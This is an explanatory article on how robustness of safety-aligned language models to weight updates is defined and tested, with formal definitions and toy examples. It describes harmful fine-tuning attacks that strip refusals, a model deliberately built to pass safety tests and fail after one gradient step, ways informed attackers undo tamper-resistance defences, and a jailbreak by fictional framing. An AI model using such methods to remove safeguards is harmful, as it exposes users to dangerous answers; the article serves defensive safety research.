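# Robustness of aligned models to updates: how it is defined, tested and affected by fine-tuning

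## What it means for a model to be robust to a set of changes

A language model is robust to updates if it still behaves safely after someone changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. An update is any change to the weights made after someone has judged the model safe. Updates include training the model further on new examples, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, and tampering with it to remove its safeguards.

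Developers routinely improve models after release, often by training them further, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Customers adapt models to their own tasks, and some systems adjust their weights even while in use, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) note in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that further training can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when the new examples are harmless. No model stays safe under every conceivable change to its weights, so anyone who claims that a model is robust has to say which changes the claim covers.

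### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple computing units. Each connection between two units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Large language models have roughly a billion to a trillion weights (OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion), and the full list is usually written $\theta$. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token.

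Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, added up over each training text and averaged over the texts. A probability of 0.5 for the right token contributes a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 contributes about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by small repeated corrections, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes as

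$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_k).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is a list that gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Subtracting a multiple of the gradient moves every weight in the direction that should reduce the loss. The multiplier $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, or step size, and applying the formula once is called a gradient step.

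The phrase "one gradient step on this dataset" does not specify a single update, because the same data and gradient give different updates at different step sizes. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and the loss $w^2$, and starts at $w = 3$, where the loss is 9 and the slope is 6. A step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.4 and lowers the loss to 5.76. A step size of 1 moves the weight to −3 and leaves the loss at 9, while a step size of 2 moves it to −9 and raises the loss to 81.

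The dataset also doesn't determine the outcome of a longer training run. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the training data before every step, so each step instead uses a small random sample, called a mini-batch. The mini-batch gradient is right on average but varies from sample to sample, so two runs on the same examples in a different order will usually end at slightly different weights.

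### Fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning and compression

The first and most expensive stage of training, pre-training, runs over billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained weights, with a smaller dataset and a narrower purpose. Qi and colleagues write the result as $\theta + \Delta\theta$, where $\theta$ is the old weights and $\Delta\theta$ is a change meant to make the desired responses in the new dataset more probable. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests. A customer who later fine-tunes the same model on, say, legal contracts adjusts the same weights that the developer's safety training adjusted.

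Full fine-tuning may move every weight, so $\Delta\theta$ is as long a list as $\theta$ itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, that is now a common form of update. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. In GPT-3, a matrix with 12,288 rows and columns has about 151 million entries, while the two thin matrices with $r = 4$ have 98,304 in total. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the model is initially identical to the old one. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, which cut the file that stores the result of fine-tuning from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Whoever runs the model can then permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$, which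 gives an ordinary model with different weights.

A low-rank constraint limits the number of independent directions in the change, but not its size, because the entries of $B$ and $A$ can grow as large as training makes them.

Some updates involve no training. Quantization, for example, compresses a model by rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values. It isn't meant to change what the model refuses, yet *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that attacks on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded more often after quantization, and also after random noise was added to the weights.

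### What "aligned" means in these claims

Broadly, alignment is a model's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Studies of updates nearly always rely on a narrower notion. A researcher takes a model that passes a set of tests, changes its weights, and runs the tests again. Bakman and colleagues observe that such studies seldom define an aligned model and implicitly assume that a model is aligned if its outputs for a given set of inputs are acceptable.

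Below, "aligned" means only that a model showed a specified behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. To test for this, Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses graded 5. A good result means that the model refused these requests, as worded, in GPT-4's judgement. It is no evidence about the model's motives, and only weak evidence about how the model would respond to other kinds of request. But two people can run the test before and after an update and compare the results.

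### Where the idea of a perturbation set comes from

The modern way of stating robustness claims grew out of a discovery about image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network mislabel a picture by changing it in ways a person can hardly see. In one series of examples, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich". They named such pictures adversarial examples.

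A classifier's accuracy under random noise can be a poor guide to its accuracy under changes chosen to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes less than a tenth as large, but chosen to make it fail, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple arithmetic explanation of adversarial examples. Suppose a unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and every input is moved by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. Moving each by 0.007,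 a change too small to see, shifts the total by around a thousand times the average weight, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

To say what a classifier ought to withstand, one has to say how far the picture may change. Goodfellow and colleagues had a good reason for their choice of limit. Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range, and a classifier has no business changing its answer over a difference that the file format would throw away. In symbols, a classifier $f$ is robust at the picture $x$ if

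$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \in S, \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The expression $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number in the picture. The perturbation set $S$ contains the changes that the claim covers.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the definition into a training objective, borrowing a form from robust optimization that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

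$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

For a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, the inner maximum gives the loss under the most damaging permitted change. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pictures, and the outer minimum is over weights, so the goal is to find the network with the lowest average worst-case loss. In practice, the trainer alternates between changing the picture and updating the weights. It takes a few gradient steps on the picture to produce a damaging version, with a correction after each step to bring the change back inside $S$. It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights to reduce the loss on that version.

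If the worst-case loss is small enough for a picture, no change in $S$ can fool the network on it. This includes changes nobody has thought of, which made the method more attractive than defences against particular known attacks. However, the inner search may miss the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the searches ended at very similar losses. This is good evidence that they were not missing much, though they acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits, but only 46% of the small photographs in a harder collection. These figures measure accuracy against particular attacks and do not establish the stronger guarantee in the formula.

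### The same form for weights

Nothing in this way of speaking requires the change to be a change of input. Let $U$ be a set of updates, and let each member $u$ be a rule that takes the current weights $\theta$ and returns new ones, $u(\theta)$. Then

> a model with weights $\theta$ is robust to $U$ if $u(\theta)$ meets the specification for every $u$ in $U$.

$U$ might consist of all changes that move no weight by more than some $\epsilon$, the single rule "round every weight to four bits", or every change that a given fine-tuning procedure can produce from a given dataset.

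Whether a model is robust depends on which updates $U$ contains. Every model that is safe today is robust if $U$ contains only the update that does nothing, and no model is robust if $U$ contains all possible changes, because one of them replaces the weights with those of an unsafe model of the same size. Every claim of interest uses a set between these extremes. A single update in $U$ that makes the model unsafe is enough to refute the claim, so enlarging $U$ can make the claim harder to satisfy but never easier.

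Researchers studied robustness to weight changes before safety fine-tuning was the concern. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) applied damaging weight changes during training, but still to make classifiers robust to altered images. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) made robustness to weight changes the goal itself. They allowed each entry of a layer's weight matrix to change by at most a fixed amount, which can differ between layers, and bounded how much such changes can shift the gap between a classifier's scores for two classes. The motivations included compression and attacks that corrupt a model by flipping bits in the memory that stores it.

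The training objective is harder to adapt to weight changes than the definition is. In training against image changes, the trainer adjusts the weights and the imagined attacker adjusts the pixels. Tsai and colleagues point out that when the attacker changes weights instead, both adjust the same numbers in opposite directions, and each training step also shifts the region the attacker may search. They addressed this by deriving a formula that bounds the damage in advance and training against it.

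### What the form leaves open

Anyone who uses the definition has to settle the specification, the set, and how literally to take the word "every".

Robustness is usually easy to specify for image classifiers, since the label should stay the same. An updated language model cannot meet that standard, because people fine-tune models to change their answers. The specification must therefore identify the behaviour that has to persist, such as refusing to help build a weapon, and leave the rest free to change. It must also establish whether one lapse in ten thousand prompts counts as a failure. A model that refuses everything would pass many such specifications, so utility, its performance on ordinary harmless tasks, must be tested separately.

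The set of changes $U$ is harder to justify for weights than for images. A change to an image can be called negligible if people can't see it or if it is smaller than the camera's precision, but there is no comparable standard for how far weights can move before the model counts as a different one. $U$ can be defined by distance from the original weights, by the procedure that produces the updates, or by the changes a particular kind of person is likely to make, and these definitions can give very different sets.

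The claim that a model stays safe under every update in a set is strong, and testing alone can rarely establish it because the set is usually far too large to test in full. A weaker claim is that an update drawn at random from a stated distribution will probably leave the model safe. That may be enough for a company worried about accidents, but it gives little assurance against someone who chooses the update on purpose, just as random noise on the digits gave little warning of adversarial examples. Another way to weaken the claim is to keep "every" but add a budget, so that it covers only updates that stay within a set number of training steps or amount of computing time. Mądry and colleagues compared limits of this kind to those in cryptography, where a code counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break it. A budget claim can be true when it is made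 but of little use a few years later, once computing has become cheaper.

### Why robustness to inputs is a different property

Suppose a bank's chatbot refuses a customer's request for something dangerous, but answers when the customer rewrites the request as a scene from a novel. The chatbot has failed a test of input robustness. Its weights have not changed, and it will still refuse the next customer who asks plainly.

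Qi and colleagues imagine a school taking a model that refuses dangerous requests and fine-tuning it as a tutor for its pupils. The teachers trust the developer's safety work and do not repeat the tests. If the fine-tuning has weakened the refusals, a pupil who makes a dangerous request directly may get an answer that the original model would have withheld, even though nobody has tried to trick the model. The failure also persists across conversations, because every prompt now goes to the altered weights.

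A model can be robust to changes in its inputs without being robust to updates, and vice versa. Two models that answer every prompt identically are equally robust to inputs, yet Bakman and colleagues prove that a single gradient step can make one unsafe while the other stays safe. A model might also keep refusing plain requests after every update in $U$ but comply when a request is disguised as a scene from a novel, unless the specification already covers disguised requests.

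Practical defences also depend on who runs the model. A company that runs one on its own servers can use a filter to block suspicious prompts before they reach the model. If the company publishes the weights, whoever downloads the model gets it without the filter and chooses how to update it.

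## Writing the claim down: the main definitions compared

Definitions of robustness to updates differ in which updates they cover and how much harm they allow, so the same model can satisfy some and fail others.

### One gradient step of any size

Bakman and colleagues start from a forbidden set $O$, which contains the pairs $(x, y)$ of prompt and response that the model must never produce. It might pair a request for bomb-making instructions with every response that gives usable ones. A model $f_\theta$ is statically $O$-aligned if

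$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in O.$$

The developer chooses $O$, which can differ between applications and change over time.

To cover updates, they add a dataset $V$ and consider a single gradient step on it,

$$\theta_+^{\alpha} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; V),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The model is $V$-robust $O$-aligned if it is statically $O$-aligned with the weights $\theta_+^{\alpha}$ for every $\alpha \ge 0$. The update set $U$ therefore contains one update for each step size, all in the same direction. A step of size zero leaves the weights alone, so a $V$-robust model is also statically aligned.

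This standard is demanding because it applies to "every step size". Bakman and colleagues defend it by arguing that a large step may make a model less useful but should not teach it behaviour that it used to avoid. They also call one-step robustness a "necessary prerequisite" for robustness to fine-tuning, reasoning that a model that fails after one step cannot stay aligned over many. That claim needs a qualification, which a very small network can illustrate.

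### A test on a network with two weights

Let $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$, with both weights equal to 1, so that the input 1 gives the output 1. The dataset $V$ holds a single example, the input 1 with the correct output 0.9, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(f(1) - 0.9)^2$. The error is 0.1. The slope of the loss for each weight is the error times the other weight, which is also 0.1. One step of size $\alpha$ therefore moves both weights to $1 - 0.1\alpha$, and the network then multiplies its input by

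$$(1 - 0.1\alpha)^2.$$

Suppose the only forbidden pair is the input 1 with the output 0.5. As $\alpha$ grows from zero, the multiplier falls smoothly from 1 and passes through 0.5 near $\alpha = 2.93$, so the network is not $V$-robust.

Ordinary fine-tuning of the same network, with a step size of 0.1, moves the output from 1 to 0.980, then to 0.964. The output keeps approaching 0.9 from above and never comes near 0.5, however long the training lasts. By contrast, the step of size 2.93 raises the loss on the training example from 0.005 to 0.08, so nobody trying to fit that example would keep the result.

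A model can fail the one-step test at a very large step size without failing in a run of small steps. Robustness to a single step is necessary only for claims whose update set includes that step.

The result also depends on the forbidden set. If the forbidden output is −0.5, the network passes at every step size and for any number of steps on $V$. Its two weights start equal and receive equal corrections, so its output is always a square and never negative.

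A network can pass a one-step test and still fail after several steps. Suppose the network instead starts at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, and answers a second kind of prompt with the value of $w_1$ alone. The slope for $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2$, which is zero, so a single step of any size on $V$ leaves $w_1$ at 1. But that step changes $w_2$, so $w_1$ starts to move at the next step and rises to about 1.24 over a run of small steps. If every answer above 1.2 to the second kind of prompt is forbidden, the network passes the one-step test at all step sizes but fails in an ordinary training run.

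The obvious repair is to allow only step sizes up to some $\alpha_{\max}$ that a person might use. With $\alpha_{\max} = 1$, the lowest output the original network can reach in one step is 0.81, so the network becomes robust with respect to the forbidden output 0.5. Failing the bounded definition is informative because it means a realistic run could go wrong at its first step. The prerequisite claim also becomes true for runs that may use any step size within the bound, provided the claim covers the model after every step and not just the last. A network that passes could still fail at the second step.

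A sensible bound depends on the model. Bakman and colleagues found that one step of size $10^{-3}$ on a dataset of harmless instructions left an unmodified Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as safe as before. A step of the same size on the same dataset made an unmodified Mistral-7B-Instruct much more harmful. Its mean rating from GPT-4o-mini on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.6 to 4.2, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5. With a step of size $10^{-4}$, both models kept roughly their original safety scores.

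They also trained a version of the Llama model to pass safety tests and then fail after one step, and it failed even without extreme step sizes. A safety classifier rated 95% of its responses to 500 harmful requests as safe before the update, but under 10% after one step at each of ten sizes from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$. Longer training on harmless instructions not used to build the model restored some of the lost safety, with 9% of responses safe after one step, 34% after 100 and 32% after 200. A claim that a model is safe at the end of a run can thus differ from a claim that it is safe throughout, although neither held for this model. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such extreme fragility is common in models not built to be fragile.

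### Resistance to a training budget

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) replaces the single step with a whole training run, and replaces "never" with a tolerated level of harm. An attacker fine-tunes the model on a harmful dataset. Let $h(t)$ be the model's harmfulness after $t$ steps, according to some chosen metric, and let $\varphi$ be the highest level that the defender accepts. Strong resistance means that

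$$h(t) \le \varphi \quad \text{for every } t,$$

however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance concerns the first step at which harmfulness passes the threshold,

$$t_\varphi = \min\{t : h(t) > \varphi\}.$$

The defender tries to make $t_\varphi$ larger than the number of steps that the attacker can afford. (The paper's own formula for weak resistance, taken literally, is another way of writing strong resistance. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.)

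The paper suggests setting $\varphi$ to the harmfulness of the original, guarded model before any attack. It also mentions a looser standard, which only requires the defended model to be less harmful than an undefended one after a successful attack, but it does not count this as a real defence.

Since a useless model can also be resistant, the paper adds further conditions. Stability requires the immunized model $M^*$ to perform about as well as the ordinary model $M$ on a harmless reference dataset, before anyone fine-tunes either of them:

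$$g(M, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M^*, D_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $g$ is a measure of capability. Generalization requires the defence to work against harmful examples that the defender did not have when building it. These may come from the same domain, as when both sides use toxic comments but different ones, or from another domain, as when a defence built on toxic comments faces an attack with answers to criminal questions.

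The last condition, trainability, is optional. It requires that harmless fine-tuning still works at about the usual speed. If $M^*$ needs $t_1$ steps to reach a given performance on a harmless dataset and $M$ needs $t_2$, then $|t_1 - t_2|$ should be at most some small $\epsilon$. A model that nobody can fine-tune would be safe from attack, but people with harmless purposes would have a reason to remove the defence.

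The paper's small demonstration shows how little a good score can establish. GPT-4 rated the answers of Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat to harmful questions from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the original model's mean rating of 1.22 served as $\varphi$. After 75 steps of harmful training, an immunized version also scored 1.22, but its answers had decayed into strings of common words. The defence also failed at a higher learning rate, and it prevented harmless fine-tuning. The paper concludes that the experiment establishes neither weak nor strong resistance, because showing weak resistance would take much longer runs under many training set-ups, and showing strong resistance would probably take a mathematical proof.

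None of the conditions rules out the decay into nonsense, because the stability condition applies only before the attack. A defender who fears misuse may be happy with a model that breaks when someone tampers with it, but a hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own records would not be.

The conditions cover supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies prompts paired with the desired answers. They leave out reinforcement learning, direct editing of the weights, and attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch.

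### Recovery time and certificates

Weak resistance leads naturally to a number that one can measure or try to bound. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it for a fully specified attack protocol $A$. The protocol fixes which weights the attacker trains, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the step sizes and the way of sampling the data. If $\theta_t$ denotes the weights after $t$ steps, the recovery time is

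$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \min\{t : \mathbb{E}_A[\mathcal{L}_{D}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the average loss on the attacker's dataset $D$, and $\mathbb{E}_A$ averages over the randomness of training. If the loss never falls to $\epsilon$, the recovery time is infinite.

An attacker can choose among protocols, so the relevant quantity for a family $\mathfrak{A}$ of attacks is the shortest recovery time in it. A certificate is a lower bound on that minimum, calculated from some property $\gamma(\theta)$ of the released weights:

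$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \min_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A).$$

The bound must hold for every model in a stated class. If the model's loss starts above $\epsilon$, every attack needs at least one step, so a certificate is informative only if it guarantees that an attack needs more than one.

A model with a single weight shows why the family matters. Let the weight start at 0, let the attacker's target be 1, and let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$. The attacker wants to reduce the loss from 0.5 to 0.005. A step of size $s$ multiplies the remaining error by $1 - s$, so recovery takes 22 steps with $s = 0.1$, 4 steps with $s = 0.5$, and one step with $s = 1$. A certificate of 22 steps would be correct for the protocol with $s = 0.1$, but it would not hold against an attacker who raised $s$ to 0.5.

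The count also leaves out some of the attacker's work. Rosati and colleagues let the attacker prepare the model before counting starts, for instance by a function-preserving rescaling, which changes the weights but none of the outputs. A certificate stated in compute would have to include this preparation. Such a certificate can also account for utility by considering only attacks that keep the model's general performance within a set tolerance.

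The threshold in the formula applies to the average over runs, so recovery time can be long even if a good share of attackers succeed early. The loss on $D$ measures how probable the model makes the particular answers in the attacker's dataset, not how harmful the model is. A model might comply with dangerous requests in its own words while that loss is still high, or it might memorise the answers in $D$ and still refuse everything else. An evaluator can instead count the steps until a harmfulness score reaches a set level. "Recovery time" below covers both versions, so any report of a recovery time should state which measure was used.

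### Loss of alignment as a matter of degree

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, wanted a measure that changes smoothly with the weights, because they went on to study how curvature affects its growth during fine-tuning. They divide alignment into skills, such as refusing dangerous requests or giving accurate medical information. Each skill $i$ has a reference distribution $\mathcal{D}_i$ of prompts with ideal responses. The model's utility for the skill is

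$$u_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_i}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. If an update takes the original weights $\theta^*$ to $\theta$, the loss of alignment is $\Delta u_i = u_i(\theta^*) - u_i(\theta)$.

They then assume that the original model is already ideal, meaning that it gives each response with exactly the probability that $\mathcal{D}_i$ prescribes. Under this assumption the loss of alignment becomes

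$$\Delta u_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_{\theta^*}(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model to the updated one. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The average covers prompts that test the skill, regardless of the data used for fine-tuning.

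Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealised. Without it, KL divergence measures how much the model's behaviour changes, not whether the change is harmful. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 80% of the time, and an update raises this to 99%. The KL divergence is 0.43. An update from 99% to 80% gives only 0.18, so the improvement looks worse than the deterioration. The original quantity $\Delta u_i$, with refusal as the ideal response, has the right sign in both cases (−0.21 for the improvement and +0.21 for the deterioration).

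It also increases with changes that don't matter. If a model has two ways of wording a refusal, and an update changes their frequencies from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.76, even though the model still refuses every time.

A small divergence is more useful evidence than a large one. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any class of responses can differ between two models by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. An average divergence of 0.02 over a set of dangerous prompts therefore means that the average rate of harmful answers to them has risen by at most 10 percentage points. This limit is loose if the original rate was near zero, but it does not assume that the original model was ideal.

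Turning the measure back into a yes-or-no claim requires a threshold. Springer and colleagues consider alignment as a whole to have failed when any critical skill falls below an acceptable level.

### One invented model under each definition

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model with one fixed procedure and stops at intervals to send it 200 harmful requests. Harmfulness is the share of requests that get a harmful answer. In this invented example, it is 0.05 before the update, 0.12 after 50 steps, 0.31 after 200 and 0.60 after 1,000, and the threshold is 0.2.

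| Definition | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Static $O$-alignment | No, since 5% of answers are harmful before any update |
| $V$-robust $O$-alignment | No, since this includes static alignment |
| Strong resistance | No, since harmfulness is 0.31 after 200 steps |
| Weak resistance | Yes for a budget of 50 steps, no for 200, unknown in between |
| Recovery time to harmfulness above 0.2 | More than 50 steps and at most 200, for this procedure |
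| Certificate | None; measurements from one procedure prove no lower bound for others |
| KL-based loss of alignment | Unknown, but at least 0.6 on these requests after 1,000 steps |

The verdict for 50 steps assumes that harmfulness did not rise above 0.2 and fall back between the tests. It also depends on the threshold. If the evaluator follows the stricter suggestion and sets $\varphi$ at the original model's 0.05, the model has failed by step 50. With a threshold of 0.5, it would pass at 200 steps.

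The run cannot supply a certificate, but it limits what anyone could certify. If its results are typical of the procedure, no valid certificate for a family that includes the procedure can cover more than 200 steps. The KL figure comes from Pinsker's inequality. A rise of 55 percentage points requires a divergence of at least $2 \times 0.55^2$, or about 0.6, and the true value could be far higher. The data provide no evidence about stability, generalization or trainability, because the evaluator tested one kind of attack and no harmless tasks.

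### When a model samples its answers

The invented model fails static alignment by a wide margin, but a far safer model would also fail. The definition treats a model as a function with one response per prompt. But in use, a language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, which are never exactly zero. Unless the sampling rule excludes unlikely tokens, every response in the forbidden set has some chance of appearing, so no such model strictly satisfies the definition.

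The definition can be applied under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one response per prompt. But most users don't get the greedy response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to several models. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

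An automatic judge scored these answers, and with so many samples even rare mistakes add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would, on average, mark 63% of the requests as having produced at least one harmful answer. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the Llama figure unless they are much more common on Llama's answers.

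Angell and colleagues define the query risk of a prompt as the probability that the model's answer to it is harmful. This suggests a version of the robustness claim that a model with random outputs can meet. For every update $u$ in $U$ and every prompt $x$ in a stated set,

$$\Pr_{y \sim \pi_{u(\theta)}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(x, y) \in O\big] \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the highest acceptable risk. A suitable $\delta$ depends on how often people will send the prompt. At a risk of one in a million, a million queries a day produce about one harmful answer a day.

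In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) give a way to check such a claim. They draw $n$ independent answers to a prompt, count the bad ones, and compute an upper limit on the true probability of a bad answer (the Clopper–Pearson bound). If all $n$ answers are good, the limit at 95% confidence is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$, which is 0.3% for a thousand answers. With 313 prompts, a few of the separate limits would probably be wrong by chance. For all the limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, the limit for a thousand good answers per prompt must rise to about 0.9%.

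The limit applies only to the weights that produced the answers. An update can leave the greedy answer to a prompt unchanged while raising the risk of sampling a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a hundred, so the evaluator has to draw new samples after each update.

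## Choosing the set of updates

An evaluator who has to repeat the tests after each update needs to know which updates to expect, and that depends mainly on who will change the weights and why. If a hospital updates a model to summarize its records better and a criminal updates the same model to remove its refusals, a robustness claim that covers the hospital's updates may not hold for the criminal's.

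### Accidents and attacks

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a safety regime from a security regime. In the safety regime, nobody wants to remove the safeguards, and the aim is to prevent accidental damage. Training on harmless examples can cause such damage. Reinforcement learning can too, if unsafe behaviour happens to earn a reward, because it strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. In the security regime, a motivated attacker chooses the update, so a robustness claim has to hold even for the worst update in the set.

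A model's measured robustness can depend heavily on whether the set of updates includes those made by an informed attacker. Rosati and colleagues built a defence that changes the weights before release so that further training becomes extremely slow or ruins the model. They prove the slowdown for standard training methods, but they also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by using a larger model. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, undoing the strongest setting raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The defence could prevent accidents, but an informed attacker would need only a better graphics card and more time to undo it.

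The choice of $U$ depends on the attacker's access as much as on the motive. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* notes that someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can change the architecture, the loss and the way the model produces answers. A customer of a fine-tuning service only uploads examples, and the provider runs the training, so $U$ contains only the updates that the provider's training method can produce from datasets that pass the provider's screening. The provider can also add safety examples during training or repair the model afterwards. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that these measures require central control over fine-tuning, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

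A fine-tuning service still has to consider attackers, because they can write training data that passes moderation but produces a harmful model. However, the provider can test each updated model and refuse to run any that fail. A developer who publishes weights can't do this, so their claim about robustness has to be right before release.

### Ways to define the set

The most general definition of $U$ includes all weights within some distance of the original, whatever method produced them, even one that nobody has invented yet. This definition suits mathematical proofs. However, a long run of harmless fine-tuning may end outside the limit, and a small change in the weights can still cause a large change in behaviour. The measure of distance also affects which updates are included. With 8 billion weights, a limit of 1 on the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes)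 lets one weight move by 1, or all of them by about 0.00001 each.

At the other extreme, $U$ can consist of a few gradient steps on a named dataset. Anyone with the data can check robustness to these updates with little compute, and that may be enough for a hospital that knows exactly what it will train on. But the result gives little assurance about fine-tuning on another customer's data.

A claim about attackers usually has to cover a family of training procedures within a limit on resources, and the family should include a wide range of step sizes. Rosati and colleagues trained a defended version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about hazardous biology and measured how many steps it needed to answer more than 60% correctly. At the smallest step size it had not reached that score after 510 steps, while at ten times that size it needed about 66. An evaluator who tried only the smallest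 step size would have greatly overestimated the defence.

The cost limit could be measured in training steps, which are easy to count, but they leave out the extra memory and time that an attacker may use on each one. Money covers both, though skill is harder to price. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents are reducing the need for engineering expertise, so a budget that assumes an unskilled attacker may become too small as agents improve.

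For accidents, $U$ can be a distribution over the fine-tuning that customers ordinarily do. Suppose a provider samples 60 past customer jobs at random, repeats them on a new model, and finds that all 60 results are safe. The provider can then be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such jobs would make the model unsafe. If 10,000 customers each fine-tune one model, there could still be almost 500 unsafe models. The estimate also stops being valid if customers start fine-tuning in new ways.

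Publishers of open weights do not see how users update their models, so they have to guess at the distribution of updates. Their announcements are a reasonable place to start. Amazon (2026) offered the weights of its Ergo model partly so that customers could adapt it with their own data. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes tools for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Meta's Muse Spark Open, so a sample of likely updates to that model should include both.

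Some updates need no new examples. Someone will almost certainly compress a large open model. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, for instance, offers compressed copies of Meta's model, including one that stores most weights in about four bits each. Since only a few compression formats are in common use, an evaluator can often test them all. People also prune models by setting the less important weights to zero.

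Merging combines the weights of two models of the same shape, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, into

$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\theta'.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the second model replaces the first, so a claim that covers merging has to limit $\lambda$ or the choice of $\theta'$.

Hossain and colleagues built a test suite of nine attacks that does not include compression, pruning or merging, so a model that did well on it could still fail after one of these. Testing each update separately would not be enough either, because users combine updates. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero, and the score starts at 1. If fine-tuning and compression each lower the score by 0.6, the model still refuses after either update alone, but not after both.

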